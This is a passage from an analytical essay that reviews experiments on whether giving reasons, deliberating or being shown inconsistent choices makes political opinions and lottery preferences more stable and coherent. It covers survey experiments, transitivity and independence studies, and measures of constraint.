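| Three pairs expected to share reasons | −0.010 (−0.083 to 0.064) | 0.026 (−0.069 to 0.119) | −0.132 (−0.278 to 0.032) |

Blumenau concludes that the gain in the first sample did not replicate. The middle column can't count as a replication because it comes from the same people. But the estimates from the two separate samples, 0.086 and 0.005, are uncertain enough to be compatible. Weighting them by their precision gives a gain of about 0.05, with an interval from roughly 0 to 0.10, so a small effect remains possible.

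If the effect is real, it is hard to explain. A reduction in noise should also have made answers more stable. If people had noticed that one reason applied to several issues, the gain should have been largest for the three pairs that Blumenau chose in advance to test this: unemployment support and the top tax rate, the minimum wage and zero-hours contracts, and transgender rights and offensive speech. Those pairs showed no clear gain in any column. The largest increase in the January survey, 0.334, was between transgender rights and zero-hours contracts, which have little obvious connection. With fifteen pairs, at least one was likely to show a large increase by chance, and the pattern did not appear in the new sample.

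Giving reasons did not bring people's opinions closer together or push them further apart. This result contradicts a third prediction of the sampling model and is also evidence against the idea that people talk themselves into more extreme positions.

### The earlier stop-and-think experiment

Zaller and Feldman had tried something similar in their 1987 survey, using questions about job guarantees, government services and aid to black Americans. Interviewers read each question to half of the respondents and asked what its main phrases brought to mind before taking an answer. The other half answered first and then said what had gone through their minds. Zaller and Feldman expected the first, "stop-and-think" group to give more reliable answers.

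The results for consistency depended on how much people knew about politics. Among the most politically aware 40 per cent, a general measure of ideology predicted answers twice as strongly in the stop-and-think group as in the comparison group. Among the least aware 40 per cent, it predicted answers slightly less well in the stop-and-think group, though the difference was not significant.

Zaller and Feldman found that answers were generally less stable in the stop-and-think group. They compared the two groups on three issues at three levels of awareness, and the correlation between the May and June answers was lower in that group in eight of the nine comparisons. Among the least aware, for example, the correlation on job guarantees was 0.45, compared with 0.68 in the comparison group. These correlations are imprecise, since each comes from between 29 and 62 people.

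A flaw in the design may explain much of the difference. Interviewers offered the comparison group, but not the stop-and-think group, the option of saying they had no interest in an issue. Among the least aware respondents, 38 per cent of the comparison group gave no opinion, compared with 4 per cent of the stop-and-think group. The comparison group therefore lost many of the people whose answers were most likely to change.

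The comparison group had also done some reflecting, since its members explained their answers in May, right after giving them, and some may have remembered those explanations in June. In *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, an early report on the data, Zaller and Feldman (1987) noted that answers were unusually stable. They thought this was probably because the interval was short and respondents had to discuss the issues. Blumenau's design avoids both problems, because everyone had the same response options and the control group gave no reasons.

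### Thinking alone compared with talking

Neither experiment included people who discussed the issues with each other. Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues (2023) compared private and group deliberation in *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*. They recruited constituents of two US senators in 2017 to consider immigration reform, and analysed the responses of 402 people. Of these, 198 joined small online groups, where they watched videos about three approaches to reform and discussed them by text for 45 minutes to an hour. Another 102 went through the same videos and trade-offs alone, in a questionnaire designed to stop them from rushing. The remaining 102, the control group, had access to the same material but could easily skip it.

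Everyone then answered 41 questions covering nine kinds of outcome. On average, group deliberation raised scores by 5.8 percentage points relative to the control group, and private deliberation by 3.3 points. Much of group deliberation's advantage came from how people felt about the experience. Attitudes to the session improved by 10 points after group deliberation and 4 after private deliberation, and enthusiasm about the issue rose by 9 and 3 points respectively. Scores on a factual quiz rose by 4 points after group deliberation and 7 after private deliberation, but this difference was not significant.

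None of the nine outcomes measured stability or constraint. The closest was a set of questions about whether people thought they had learned something, become less confused or changed their minds. These scores rose more after group deliberation, but people can sincerely report changing their minds and then change them back a month later. Blumenau also points out that people in the private condition did not have to give reasons.

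Selection may also have biased the comparison. People in the discussion groups had to turn up at a set time, and 32 of those who took part never completed the final survey. Minozzi and colleagues weighted the groups to match on characteristics such as age, education and political interest, but weighting cannot remove differences that they did not measure. Their results give some reason to prefer talking, mostly because people liked it more, but do not show whether talking makes opinions steadier.

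### When analysing reasons unsettles a preference

Some psychologists have found that thinking about reasons can make preferences worse. In Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991), 49 students tasted and rated strawberry jams that experts had already rated. Students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with the experts than students who just rated the jams. In a second study, 243 students chose between college courses. Some analysed their reasons and others evaluated every feature of every course, and both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than a control group's did.

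Agreement with experts is a questionable standard for jam, since a student who prefers the experts' least favourite has not made a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) used a more defensible standard, people's later satisfaction with their own choice. They asked some participants to list what they liked and disliked about each of a set of art posters, then let all participants choose one to take home. By phone a few weeks later, those who had listed reasons reported being less satisfied with their posters. Wilson and colleagues accept that a change of attitude after reflection isn't bad in itself, and that the new attitude might even be better informed. They worry that people focus on features that sound like plausible reasons, even if those features had mattered little to them before.

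This would explain poor choices, but not necessarily inconsistent ones. For example, Ruth might be rating a flat that scores 8 out of 10 for how its rooms feel and 4 for its commute. If she normally gives the rooms 60 per cent of the weight, she will rate it 6.4. When she has to give reasons, she may find the commute easier to talk about and give it 70 per cent of the weight, which lowers her rating to 5.2. If she does this every time, her ratings will be consistent, although she may end up in a flat she dislikes. They will become unstable only if the weights change from one occasion to the next.

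There is some evidence that thinking about reasons makes people's judgments less consistent. *The Devil Is in the Deliberation* (Nordgren and Dijksterhuis, 2009) describes an experiment by Levine, Halberstadt and Goldstone (1996) in which people rated many faces that varied in six features. Those who thought about their reasons first were less consistent in how they weighted the features. They might treat a hooked nose as attractive in one face and less so in another. But Levine and colleagues did not test whether people gave the same face different ratings on different occasions.

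Nordgren and Dijksterhuis tested this by asking students to rate a set of objects twice in one session, 40 to 50 minutes apart. They mixed in extra objects to make earlier ratings harder to remember. They told some students to think hard about their reasons and others to go with their first impression. In the third experiment, another group received neither instruction. The table shows the average change in a student's rating of the same object, on a scale with a range of 50 points.

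| Objects rated | Students | Told to deliberate | Told to use first impressions | No instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese characters | 32 | 7.85 | 5.83 | |
| Paintings | 73 | 3.82 | 3.09 | |
| Jellybeans | 60 | 4.72 | 3.19 | 3.44 |

Students who deliberated were less consistent in all three experiments. In the jellybean experiment, students with no instruction were about as consistent as those who used first impressions, which suggests that deliberation lowered consistency. Deliberating also did not make students better at distinguishing paintings from the Museum of Modern Art in New York from those from the Museum of Bad Art in Boston. In two further experiments, the loss of consistency depended on how complex the information was. This supports the idea that unstable weights were responsible, since weights have less room to vary when there is very little information to weigh.

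The statistical evidence is fairly weak, because the samples were small and the differences for Chinese characters and paintings were both at about the 5 per cent significance threshold. The students told to deliberate also did so only briefly. When first rating the Chinese characters, they spent an average of 4.6 seconds on each one, less than the 6 seconds that Blumenau's control group typically spent on the introduction to an issue. The experiments may have tested the effect of interrupting a quick judgement of taste more than the effect of careful thought.

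Lee, Amir and Ariely (2009), in *In Search of Homo Economicus*, offer some support from a different method. In five experiments, people chose between pairs of products, and those who relied more on their emotional reactions made more consistent choices. Calvillo and Penaloza (2009), in *Are complex decisions better left to the unconscious?*, failed to replicate a related effect reported by Dijksterhuis, that people make better complex decisions after a period of distraction than after conscious thought. Several other teams had also failed to replicate it. These failures concern the quality of decisions after distraction, so they do not directly contradict the findings on consistency.

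Even Nordgren recommends some analysis. In a Kellogg Insight summary of the research (2010), he suggests that house-hunters narrow their options using firm criteria such as location and price, then trust their first impressions of what remains.

Zaller and Feldman thought that this kind of disruption might explain their results. Less politically aware people tend to rely on feelings when they answer political questions, so asking them for reasons could distract them from what normally guides them. Blumenau's much larger experiment gives little sign of this. Its interval excludes an average fall in stability of more than about 0.04, and people who paid little attention to politics did not respond differently from the rest. Asking for reasons may distort political opinions less than it distorts judgments of a jellybean's taste, because political opinions may be easier to put into words.

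Spending a minute per issue thinking of reasons alone and writing them down is therefore not enough to make political attitudes noticeably steadier. Some group studies have found that opinions on different issues fit together better after deliberation. If those gains are real, they probably depend on something Blumenau's respondents lacked, such as new information, objections from other people or many more hours of thought. Giving reasons may still be necessary, because an objection can hardly change Ruth's mind unless she considers whether it undermines her own reasons.

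## Whether people correct inconsistent choices when shown them

People who list reasons for one policy at a time may never notice that two of their answers conflict. To point out such conflicts, some economists ask people to make several choices, show them which ones together break a rule such as transitivity, and let them change the choices, reject the rule or leave both alone. When people change their choices, researchers often conclude that the original ones were mistakes. People who reject the rule may have preferences that it does not allow.

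Nearly all of these experiments use lotteries, meaning options that pay different amounts with known probabilities. The rules for choosing consistently between lotteries are exact, so a computer can find every violation.

### What the rules require

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) show in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* why someone might violate transitivity on purpose. In their example, one random draw determines what each of three lotteries pays.

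| | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| Lottery 2 | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| Lottery 3 | €9 | €9 | €9 |

A person who hates regret might choose lottery 2 over lottery 1 to avoid getting €5 when they could have had €14. They might also choose lottery 3 over lottery 2 to avoid getting €3 instead of €9, and lottery 1 over lottery 3 to avoid getting €9 instead of €24. Each choice has a reason, but no ranking of the lotteries fits all three. In an older experiment with smaller prizes, 21 of 100 people chose in this cycle.

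Independence is harder to grasp. If a person prefers lottery *p* to lottery *q*, mixing each of them with the same third lottery *r* should not reverse the preference:

if *p* ≻ *q*, then λ*p* + (1 − λ)*r* ≻ λ*q* + (1 − λ)*r*

Here ≻ means "is preferred to" and λ is the probability of getting *p* or *q* instead of *r*. The economist Maurice Allais devised the most famous challenge to this rule in the 1950s. Suppose Ruth draws one of 100 tickets. She first chooses between A and B, then between C and D.

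| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A, because it makes them rich for certain, and then D, because C and D both probably pay nothing and D has the bigger prize. But A and B differ only on tickets 1 to 11, and so do C and D. On those tickets, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D. Expected utility theory values a lottery by the average utility *u* of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. Under this theory, with *u*(nothing) set to 0, choosing A over B implies that 0.11 × *u*($1m) is greater than 0.10 × *u*($5m), and choosing D over C implies the reverse.

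Two other rules are simpler. The irrelevant-alternatives rule requires someone who picks an option from a set of three to pick it again when one of the other two is removed. A person breaks it by choosing a 20 per cent chance of $10 over both a 40 per cent chance of $6 and a 20 per cent chance of $7, then switching to the $6 lottery when the $7 one is removed. Dominance requires people to choose one lottery over another if it gives them at least as good a chance of reaching every amount and a better chance of reaching some amount. If two lotteries both offer a 20 per cent chance of €30, a person should choose the one that also offers a 42 per cent chance of €9 over the one that also offers a 38 per cent chance of €9.

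### Arguing with people about independence

The statistician Leonard Savage violated his own theory of rational choice when he first considered Allais's problem, then persuaded himself that he had made an error. In *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, Dietrich, Staras and Sugden examine his reasoning in light of economists' claims that they can identify the latent preferences of people whose choices violate such theories. Savage may have uncovered a preference he already had, or he may have acquired a new one because he was committed to the theory.

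MacCrimmon (1968) discussed rule-breaking choices with participants in person and let them change their minds. According to *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026), people found transitivity compelling and wanted to correct their violations of it. But Bayle, Dubois and Varaine also point out that early studies of this kind had small samples and weak or no financial incentives, and that experimenters sometimes guided the revisions.

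Slovic and Tversky (1974) gave people arguments for and against their answers to problems like Allais's, and few changed their answers. The study had only 29 participants, and the choices were hypothetical. However, Bayle and colleagues cite two much larger recent experiments in which violations of the independence axiom also persisted after participants saw arguments for it.

### Letting people reject the rule

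People may feel that they ought to agree with an experimenter's argument. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to avoid this by first asking people which rules they wanted to follow. In a laboratory experiment, 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, saw each rule as a diagram in which coloured circles stood for unknown lotteries. For each rule, they decided whether to have a later choice made according to the rule or to make that choice themselves. They then chose between real lotteries. When their choices broke a rule they had picked, they saw the rule and the choices side by side and could change either, both or neither.

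People picked the standard rules about 85 per cent of the time, but those who had picked a rule still broke it in 30 per cent of cases. The rate was 24 per cent among those who had not picked it, a difference that was not significant.

Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered people the opposite of each rule. The opposite of transitivity, for example, is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer C to A. People picked these opposites only about 10 per cent of the time, so they were not just agreeing to everything. Those who did pick one often "broke" it by choosing sensibly, and they then had the same chance to revise. The table shows what people did about each conflict, with the number of conflicts in brackets. Repetition means making the same choice when asked again. Branch independence is the part of independence that Allais's problem tests, in which only the shared outcome changes.

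| Rule | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left both | Changed choices to fit the opposite rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 79% (52) | 0% | 13% | 43% (7) |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 78% (63) | 2% | 19% | 14% (42) |
| Transitivity | 66% (41) | 5% | 17% | 0% (22) |
| Branch independence | 55% (22) | 0% | 41% | 25% (8) |
| Independence | 34% (96) | 16% | 47% | 24% (29) |
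| Dominance | 29% (194) | 21% | 49% | 44% (16) |
| All | 47% (468) | 13% | 37% | 20% (124) |

Overall, people were more than three times as likely to change their choices as to drop a standard rule. With the opposite rules, they dropped the rule more often (35 per cent) than they changed their choices (20 per cent). Nielsen and Rehbeck concluded that violations of the standard rules are often mistakes by people's own standards.

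The results for independence do not support this conclusion well. Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated that part of the experiment online with 500 people. When picking rules, people still preferred independence to its opposite by 75 per cent to 25, but they changed their choices to fit the rule they had picked in 31 per cent of conflicts, whichever of the two it was.

Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the laboratory data so that people who broke a rule many times did not count for more. They found a clear difference between a rule and its opposite only for transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. For repetition and branch independence, there were too few conflicts with the opposite rule to support a firm conclusion. The evidence on independence is stronger because the online experiment produced 471 conflicts with the rule and 216 with its opposite.

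In 2025, Bayle and colleagues repeated the test of irrelevant alternatives online with 451 Americans. The average person resolved 21 per cent of their conflicts by changing their choices to fit the rule, compared with 7 per cent for its opposite. The difference was significant, but both figures were lower than the 71 and 17 per cent in the original laboratory experiment. Inattention may explain much of the drop. In the new experiment, 78 per cent of people picked the rule and 51 per cent picked its opposite, so at least 29 per cent picked both, even though the two always contradict each other.

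Bayle and colleagues suggest that people correct violations of simple rules but often fail to recognise violations of complex ones, even when someone points them out. Independence and dominance could be hard to follow in lotteries with several outcomes. If so, someone who keeps conflicting choices may not have understood the conflict, so their decision is weak evidence that they reject the rule.

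### Showing people two versions of one choice

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) broke independence into six simpler rules to make it easier to understand. Under one rule, a 50 per cent chance of a 50 per cent chance of a prize is worth the same as a 25 per cent chance of it. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments and presented the same investments in several ways, for example as a two-stage gamble and as a list of final probabilities. The students then saw pairs of choices side by side and said whether it made sense for the two to be the same or different. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students returned and repeated the procedure with a new set of choices.

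When two choices conflicted, the returning students made them match 46.0 per cent of the time. When their choices formed a cycle, they could rank the options or decline to, and they ranked them 72.9 per cent of the time. By the end of the second session, inconsistencies had fallen from 22.4 to 8.4 per cent of the number possible, and cycles from 38.1 to 5.3 per cent.

The fall in cycles is less impressive than it looks, because any ranking removes a cycle, even a ranking the student makes up on the spot. Among students who declined to rank the options, 46 per cent said they did not know which they preferred, and only 15 per cent said the options were equally good.

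Students broke one of the six rules about as often at the end (14.2 per cent) as at the start (13.9 per cent). They broke it by making a different choice at a later stage if they had earlier turned down a safe investment. Benjamin and colleagues think some people may really want to take the rejected option into account.

The revisions did not make students clearly more or less risk-averse. A simple count showed slightly more risk-taking as the sessions went on, but a fitted model showed no systematic change in risk aversion.

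Breig and Feldman showed people their earlier choices about dividing money between risky outcomes and let them revise, without mentioning a rule. Herweg and colleagues report that studies of this type generally find that choices move closer to expected utility theory, so some of the gain does not depend on naming a rule that people might feel obliged to follow. Nielsen and Rehbeck object that when people do not know which rule is being tested, researchers have less reason to treat the second choice as better informed than the first.

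### Whether the revised choice is the truer one

Benjamin and colleagues also asked students to reconsider pairs of choices that already matched, and the students changed these only 1.9 per cent of the time. The invitation to revise therefore does not by itself make people change their answers. But a student who wanted to look consistent would also leave matching choices alone and fix the others. The opposite rules have a similar weakness as a control, since someone who wanted to look sensible would also avoid them. Only about 1 per cent of students who revised said they had tried to please the experimenters, though people may not notice or admit doing so.

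Students explained 46 per cent of their revisions by saying that they had made a mistake the first time, and 38 per cent by saying that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both answers as support for the rules, but the second is also consistent with people constructing preferences during the exercise. Some people may also use a rule to settle choices they find difficult. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants said that the choices that broke the rule had been the most troubling, and changed them all to follow it. If that person was nearly indifferent between the options, the changes are weak evidence of which one they liked more.

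Some of the improvement carried over to new questions, but much of it did not last. Students began the second session with fewer inconsistencies than they had begun the first, even though four in five now faced different amounts of money and could not repeat remembered answers. The average number of cycles per student fell from 1.1 to 0.1 during the first session and was back up to 0.8 at the start of the second.

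Benjamin and colleagues' best test compares the choices students settled on in each of two sessions. If revision uncovers a preference people already have, they should settle on the same choices both times. Suppose Ruth prefers the safer of two investments and picks it 80 per cent of the time, independently each time. In each session, she answers two versions of the question and then resolves any conflict between her answers.

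| How Ruth resolves conflicts | Consistent within each session | Same final choice in both sessions |
|---|---|---|
| She tosses a coin | 100% | 68% |
| She always picks the investment she prefers | 100% | 92% |

A student who resolved her inconsistencies by tossing a coin would become perfectly consistent within a session, but would be no more likely to repeat her choice in the next one than if she had never revised. In the experiment, agreement between the two sessions rose from 68.1 per cent for the original choices to 72.2 per cent for the final ones. Among students who faced the same amounts of money both times, it rose from 72.5 to 77.7 per cent. The increase was significant overall, so the revisions were not purely random, but it was much smaller than would be expected from the fall in inconsistencies. Students also left some conflicts unresolved, which limited how far agreement could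 rise.

Herweg and colleagues found much less support for the rules. They ran a modified version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment in Bonn, leaving out the opposite rules, which they thought might make the standard ones look more attractive. In their main analysis, 237 people reviewed all their choices on transitivity, dominance, branch independence and a form of consistency, whether or not they had picked the rule or broken it. They called a violation a mistake if the person finally accepted the rule and followed it, and intentional if the person finally rejected the rule and still broke it. Of the violations they could classify, 70 per cent were intentional.

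Herweg and colleagues' figure depends heavily on whom they counted. When they included only people who had picked the rule at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did, the intentional share fell from 73 to 43 per cent for transitivity and from 45 to 13 per cent for dominance. Their method would also count a tired participant who had declined a rule, broken it and then changed nothing as an intentional violator, while people counted as mistaken only if they changed a choice. They considered fatigue and noted that people had changed their minds about the rule in 29 per cent of intentional cases, compared with 3 per cent of mistakes. In the other 71 per cent of intentional cases, people had declined the rule from the start, which could reflect a firm view or a failure to understand the diagram.

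### From lotteries to policies

These experiments show people exactly which of their choices conflict, which open discussion usually doesn't do. Ruth's group might discuss the empty plot for an hour without anyone learning that her choices between the library, the playground and the car park form a cycle. Listing her reasons for each choice might not reveal the cycle either. Organisers of a deliberative event could show her the cycle on a screen and ask whether she wants to change any of her choices.

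Transitivity is probably the easiest rule to use in this way, since it needs only three options and no probabilities, and people seem willing to correct violations of it. But someone with a clear ranking can still give one cyclic set of answers through random error, so it would make sense to repeat the three questions before asking them to revise. Independence matters for policies with uncertain results, such as flood defences or vaccination programmes, but there is less evidence that people want to follow it.

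None of these experiments asked about policy or morality, and some of the mistakes that people corrected may not arise there. A student who learns that half of 50 per cent is 25 per cent has fixed an error in arithmetic, but Ruth's support for both feeding the hungry and cutting benefits contains no such error. Given her beliefs about what benefits do, her views may not even conflict. Even with lotteries, when students kept conflicting choices, their most common explanation was that the two situations were different enough to justify them. People can almost always find some difference between two moral cases, so a researcher would have to find out whether it matters to them before telling them that they have been inconsistent.

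## Whether opinions on different issues fit together better

Researchers can prove that three choices form a cycle, but they have no comparable test of whether someone's views on tax, crime and energy belong together. Instead, they usually measure constraint, which is how strongly opinions on different issues correlate. If the correlations are stronger after a deliberative event than before it, researchers take this as a sign that opinions have become more coherent.

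Deliberation could raise constraint by reducing response noise, which hides part of the relationship between two opinions. It could also help people see that a principle they apply to one issue is relevant to another. Suppose Ruth supports wind farms because she worries about climate change. During a discussion of nuclear power, she learns that reactors also emit very little carbon, and decides to support them too.

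But Ruth might instead learn which positions a party or ideology groups together. If she hears that people who like wind farms usually oppose nuclear power, and she sees herself as one of them, she may decide to oppose it too. A group who reason from concern about the climate and a group who copy their own side could both end up with opinions that are strongly correlated across issues, although the two groups would disagree about nuclear power.

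### Telling less noise from a closer connection

Researchers can rule out noise as the explanation if they survey people twice after the event, a few weeks apart. Let *X* be a person's answer on tax and *Y* the answer on benefits, with a number for the survey. Then:

true correlation = √( *r*(*X*₁, *Y*₂) × *r*(*X*₂, *Y*₁) / (*r*(*X*₁, *X*₂) × *r*(*Y*₁, *Y*₂)) )

The reliability of each answer appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so it cancels. Every correlation in the formula also compares answers from different days, which removes any noise that two answers share because the person gave them in one sitting. The result is the correlation between the underlying opinions at the first survey, even if opinions change afterwards, as long as each later opinion depends only on the earlier opinion about the same issue.

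The table shows three different reasons for the observed correlation between answers on tax and benefits to rise from 0.25 to 0.35. Within each row, the two questions are as reliable as each other.

| | Tax and benefits, same survey | Tax and benefits, different surveys | Same question, both surveys | True correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the event | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After: less noise | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
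| After: opinions more closely connected | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| After: noise shared between answers | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

One survey before the event and one after would give only the first column of figures, and the three outcomes would look identical. Even the full set of surveys can't show whether opinions became more closely connected because people applied a principle or because they adopted a package of opinions, since both change the opinions themselves.

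Sturgis, Roberts and Allum studied constraint using five Deliberative Polls held in the UK in the 1990s. Luskin and colleagues describe the first, which brought 301 people to Manchester in April 1994 to discuss crime. Earlier analyses had concentrated on how many people held each view. Sturgis and colleagues compared the associations among attitude questions in the first survey with those in later surveys, across a broad range of issues. Political scientists sometimes cite the study as evidence that deliberation affects people's attitudes, which is a less specific claim than that constraint rose. Any of the explanations above could also account for a rise in these associations. Sturgis and colleagues discuss what their results imply for the validity and reliability of survey questions.

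A control group matters here too. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) analysed two large online Deliberative Polls that Stanford ran with Meta, one on the metaverse and one on generative AI. People in the control groups answered both surveys but were not briefed and did not join any discussion, and their answers still tended to move closer together.

That narrowing could raise or lower a correlation. Suppose again that opinions on tax and benefits have a true correlation of 0.5 and that half the variance in each answer is noise, so the observed correlation is 0.25. If the total variance falls by a fifth because people answer less randomly, the observed correlation rises to 0.31. If it falls by a fifth because people's real opinions move towards the middle, the observed correlation drops to 0.19. Without a control group, a researcher might attribute either change to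 the discussion.

### Seven American issues

The most favourable evidence comes from the National Issues Forums, a network of American discussion events at which people use a booklet that sets out three or four approaches to a problem. Gastil and Dillard (1999), in *Increasing Political Sophistication Through Public Deliberation*, compared participants' answers before and after forums on seven issues. They used separate measures for several kinds of fit between opinions:

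| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Coherence | Answers to questions within one attitude scale |
| Integration | Two scales on the same side, both liberal or both conservative, which should correlate positively |
| Differentiation | A liberal scale and a conservative one, which should correlate negatively |

According to a student's 2008 summary of Gastil and Dillard's article, participants' views hardly changed in coherence but became more integrated and more differentiated. The increase in differentiation was significant on five of the seven issues, and "not sure" answers became rarer on all seven. Gastil and Dillard described the gains as short-term.

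This pattern suggests that less noise in people's answers is not the whole explanation. If people had only answered less randomly after the forums, correlations between questions in the same scale should have risen by about the same proportion as correlations between scales, but correlations within scales barely changed. Participants seem to have changed how they related one approach to another.

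Participants may have learned that relationship from the booklets. The scales matched the approaches in the booklets, and the researchers classed each approach as liberal or conservative. On crime, for example, they classed tough laws and strict sentences as conservative and social reform as liberal. Someone who spends an evening comparing these approaches may discover which one follows from their own beliefs, or may just learn that tough laws and strict sentences belong together and answer accordingly afterward.

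The forum on energy shows how the scoring could penalise good reasoning. Gastil and Dillard classed wind and solar power as a liberal approach and nuclear power as a conservative one. If Ruth attended, she would reduce differentiation by deciding to support both approaches because they emit little carbon, but increase it by deciding to oppose nuclear power because the other supporters of solar power did.

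Education had similar effects to the forums. Before the forum on free speech, the correlation between the two conservative scales was 0.57 among people who had not gone beyond high school, 0.61 among people who had been to college and 0.71 among people with some graduate education. Education gives people practice in applying principles, but it also teaches them which opinions count as liberal or conservative, so this comparison can't separate these two effects either.

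### Fourteen questions about immigration

A Finnish experiment, described in *Awareness of opinion change* (Himmelroos and Christensen, 2024), had the control group that the American forums lacked, but it measured something narrower. In 2012, researchers surveyed a random sample of adults in southwestern Finland about immigration and excluded those without a clear position for or against it. They then placed 207 people in small groups with trained moderators. Eleven groups (88 people) mixed supporters and opponents, and the other 15 (119 people) each contained only one side. A control group of 369 people did not deliberate.

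In an earlier analysis of this experiment, Himmelroos and Christensen found that people in the mixed groups were more likely to change their opinions than people in the like-minded groups or the control group. The discussions had little effect on how consistent people's attitudes were. All 14 attitude questions were about immigration, and the answers formed a single dimension from support to opposition. The result therefore resembles Gastil and Dillard's finding on coherence, which also concerned answers about one subject, and does not contradict their finding on integration.

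The researchers left out people who scored near the middle of the scale, which also left little room for consistency to increase. A person whose answers point in different directions usually scores near the middle, so the sample lacked many of the people with the least consistent attitudes. Deliberation might do more for those people, who are also the ones it is most often supposed to help.

Himmelroos and Christensen also asked participants whether they had changed their minds. If Ruth brings her view of nuclear power into line with her worry about the climate, she should usually be able to say so. In the immigration experiment, participants changed sides on about two of the 14 questions on average, but 72 per cent disagreed that their position had changed. The correlation between how often people changed sides and how strongly they said they had changed was only 0.24. People who became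 more extreme were less likely to say they had changed.

This suggests that people often revise their answers without deliberately working out what a principle requires. But noise could explain part of this pattern, because someone who switches sides on two questions by chance has not changed position and would be correct to report no change.

### When movement lowers constraint

People in mixed groups changed their opinions without becoming more consistent, so a change of opinion does not by itself raise constraint. In the two online polls that Goyal and colleagues analysed, deliberating participants' rank order, from most opposed to most supportive, changed more than the control group's on 97 per cent of questions in one poll and 93 per cent in the other. Participants did not simply all shift in the same direction or move towards the average.

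Such reshuffling weakens constraint unless people's opinions on different issues shift together. Suppose opinions on tax and benefits have a true correlation of 0.5. If a good discussion of each issue changes people's opinions for reasons unrelated to the other issue, and raises the variance of each opinion by half, the correlation falls to 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. Measured constraint would then fall even though participants may have thought harder about both issues than ever before.

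People's opinions on different issues can also become correlated without them connecting the issues themselves. In a third event, held with American colleges, Goyal and colleagues matched transcripts from 116 small groups to the participants' surveys. Groups shifted towards the positions that their members voiced, and shifted more when members gave better justifications. Even people who had not spoken on a topic tended to move with their group. If the most persuasive people in one group are liberal on every issue and those in another are conservative on every issue, listeners who follow their group on each issue separately will leave with correlated opinions. Researchers could check for this by subtracting each group's average from its members' answers before calculating correlations. If the increase in correlation disappears, it came from differences between groups.

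### Learning what goes with what

Converse described knowing which positions belong to which side as knowing "what goes with what". He thought that the people who assemble these packages of positions do so for practical reasons, such as winning the support of an important group. In *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”*, Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019) tested how closely this knowledge is related to stable opinions. They used American and British surveys in which the same people answered the same policy questions twice, mostly years apart, and also said where they thought the parties or candidates stood. Freeder and colleagues counted people as having this knowledge if they put the two sides in the right order both times.

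On scales of four economic questions, people who placed the parties correctly on all four had an average correlation of 0.82 between their scores in the two surveys. The correlation was 0.34 among people who placed the parties correctly on none. General political knowledge made much less difference. Averaging over several questions, which should remove errors caused by bad wording, did little to make answers more stable among people who did not know where the parties stood.

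People had stable opinions mainly when they both knew their party's position and agreed with it. On most issues, people who knew their party's position but initially disagreed with it gave widely fluctuating answers. The exceptions included abortion, legalising marijuana and women's rights. Freeder and colleagues estimated that only 20 to 40 per cent of Americans hold stable opinions on a given issue.

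Freeder and colleagues measured stability, not constraint (how well opinions on different issues fit together), but the two are closely linked here. A person who takes a party's side on tax, health and defence will have opinions that fit together as the party's do, and can give the same answers next year by remembering where the party stands. Freeder and colleagues think the explanation that best fits their results is that many people follow their party, though they can't establish the direction of causation from their data, and some people choose a party because of an issue they already care about.

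The contrast between people who agree with their party and people who disagree is also less clear than it looks, because researchers have to sort people by their first answer, which may not match their true opinion. Suppose 80 per cent of a party's supporters agree with it on an issue, no one changes their mind, and everyone has an 85 per cent chance of giving their true opinion in each survey. In the first survey, 71 per cent will appear to agree with the party, and 82 per cent of them will give the same answer next time. Only 56 per cent of those who appear to disagree will repeat their answer, because four in ten of them actually agreed and answered wrongly the first time. A large gap would therefore appear even if people who agree and people who disagree had equally firm opinions.

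Others think the public's opinions are more coherent and stable. *Static stability and evolving constraint* uses American surveys from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s and a statistical model that separates underlying preferences from measurement error. It reports surprisingly stable preferences in all three periods and increasingly ideological ones over time, among both more and less politically sophisticated people. Freeder and colleagues object to this kind of correction because it treats all randomness as measurement error. If Ruth has only a vague feeling about tax and her answers scatter around it, the model can count that feeling as a stable preference. The finding on sophistication also conflicts less with theirs than it seems to, since they argue that general sophistication is a poor guide to whether someone knows what the parties stand for.

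Michigan State University reports that, in a study of Americans and Dutch people, those who identified strongly with an ideology had more stable positions, while strong identification with a party predicted stability only in the Netherlands. Perhaps people take their sets of opinions from an ideological camp more than from a party. Even if they do, that would not show that they had worked out for themselves why those opinions belong together.

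None of this research involved deliberation, but it plausibly explains how a Deliberative Poll could raise constraint. Participants spend part of the weekend questioning politicians from competing parties, and might well learn much more about where each party stands. Organisers could test this by asking people to place the parties before and after the event. If constraint rose mainly among participants who had learned the parties' positions and then moved towards those of their own party, packaging would be the likely explanation. Blumenau's respondents, who wrote down reasons on their own, heard nothing new about the parties, and their small gain in constraint did not reappear in a second sample.

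### Whether more constraint is an improvement

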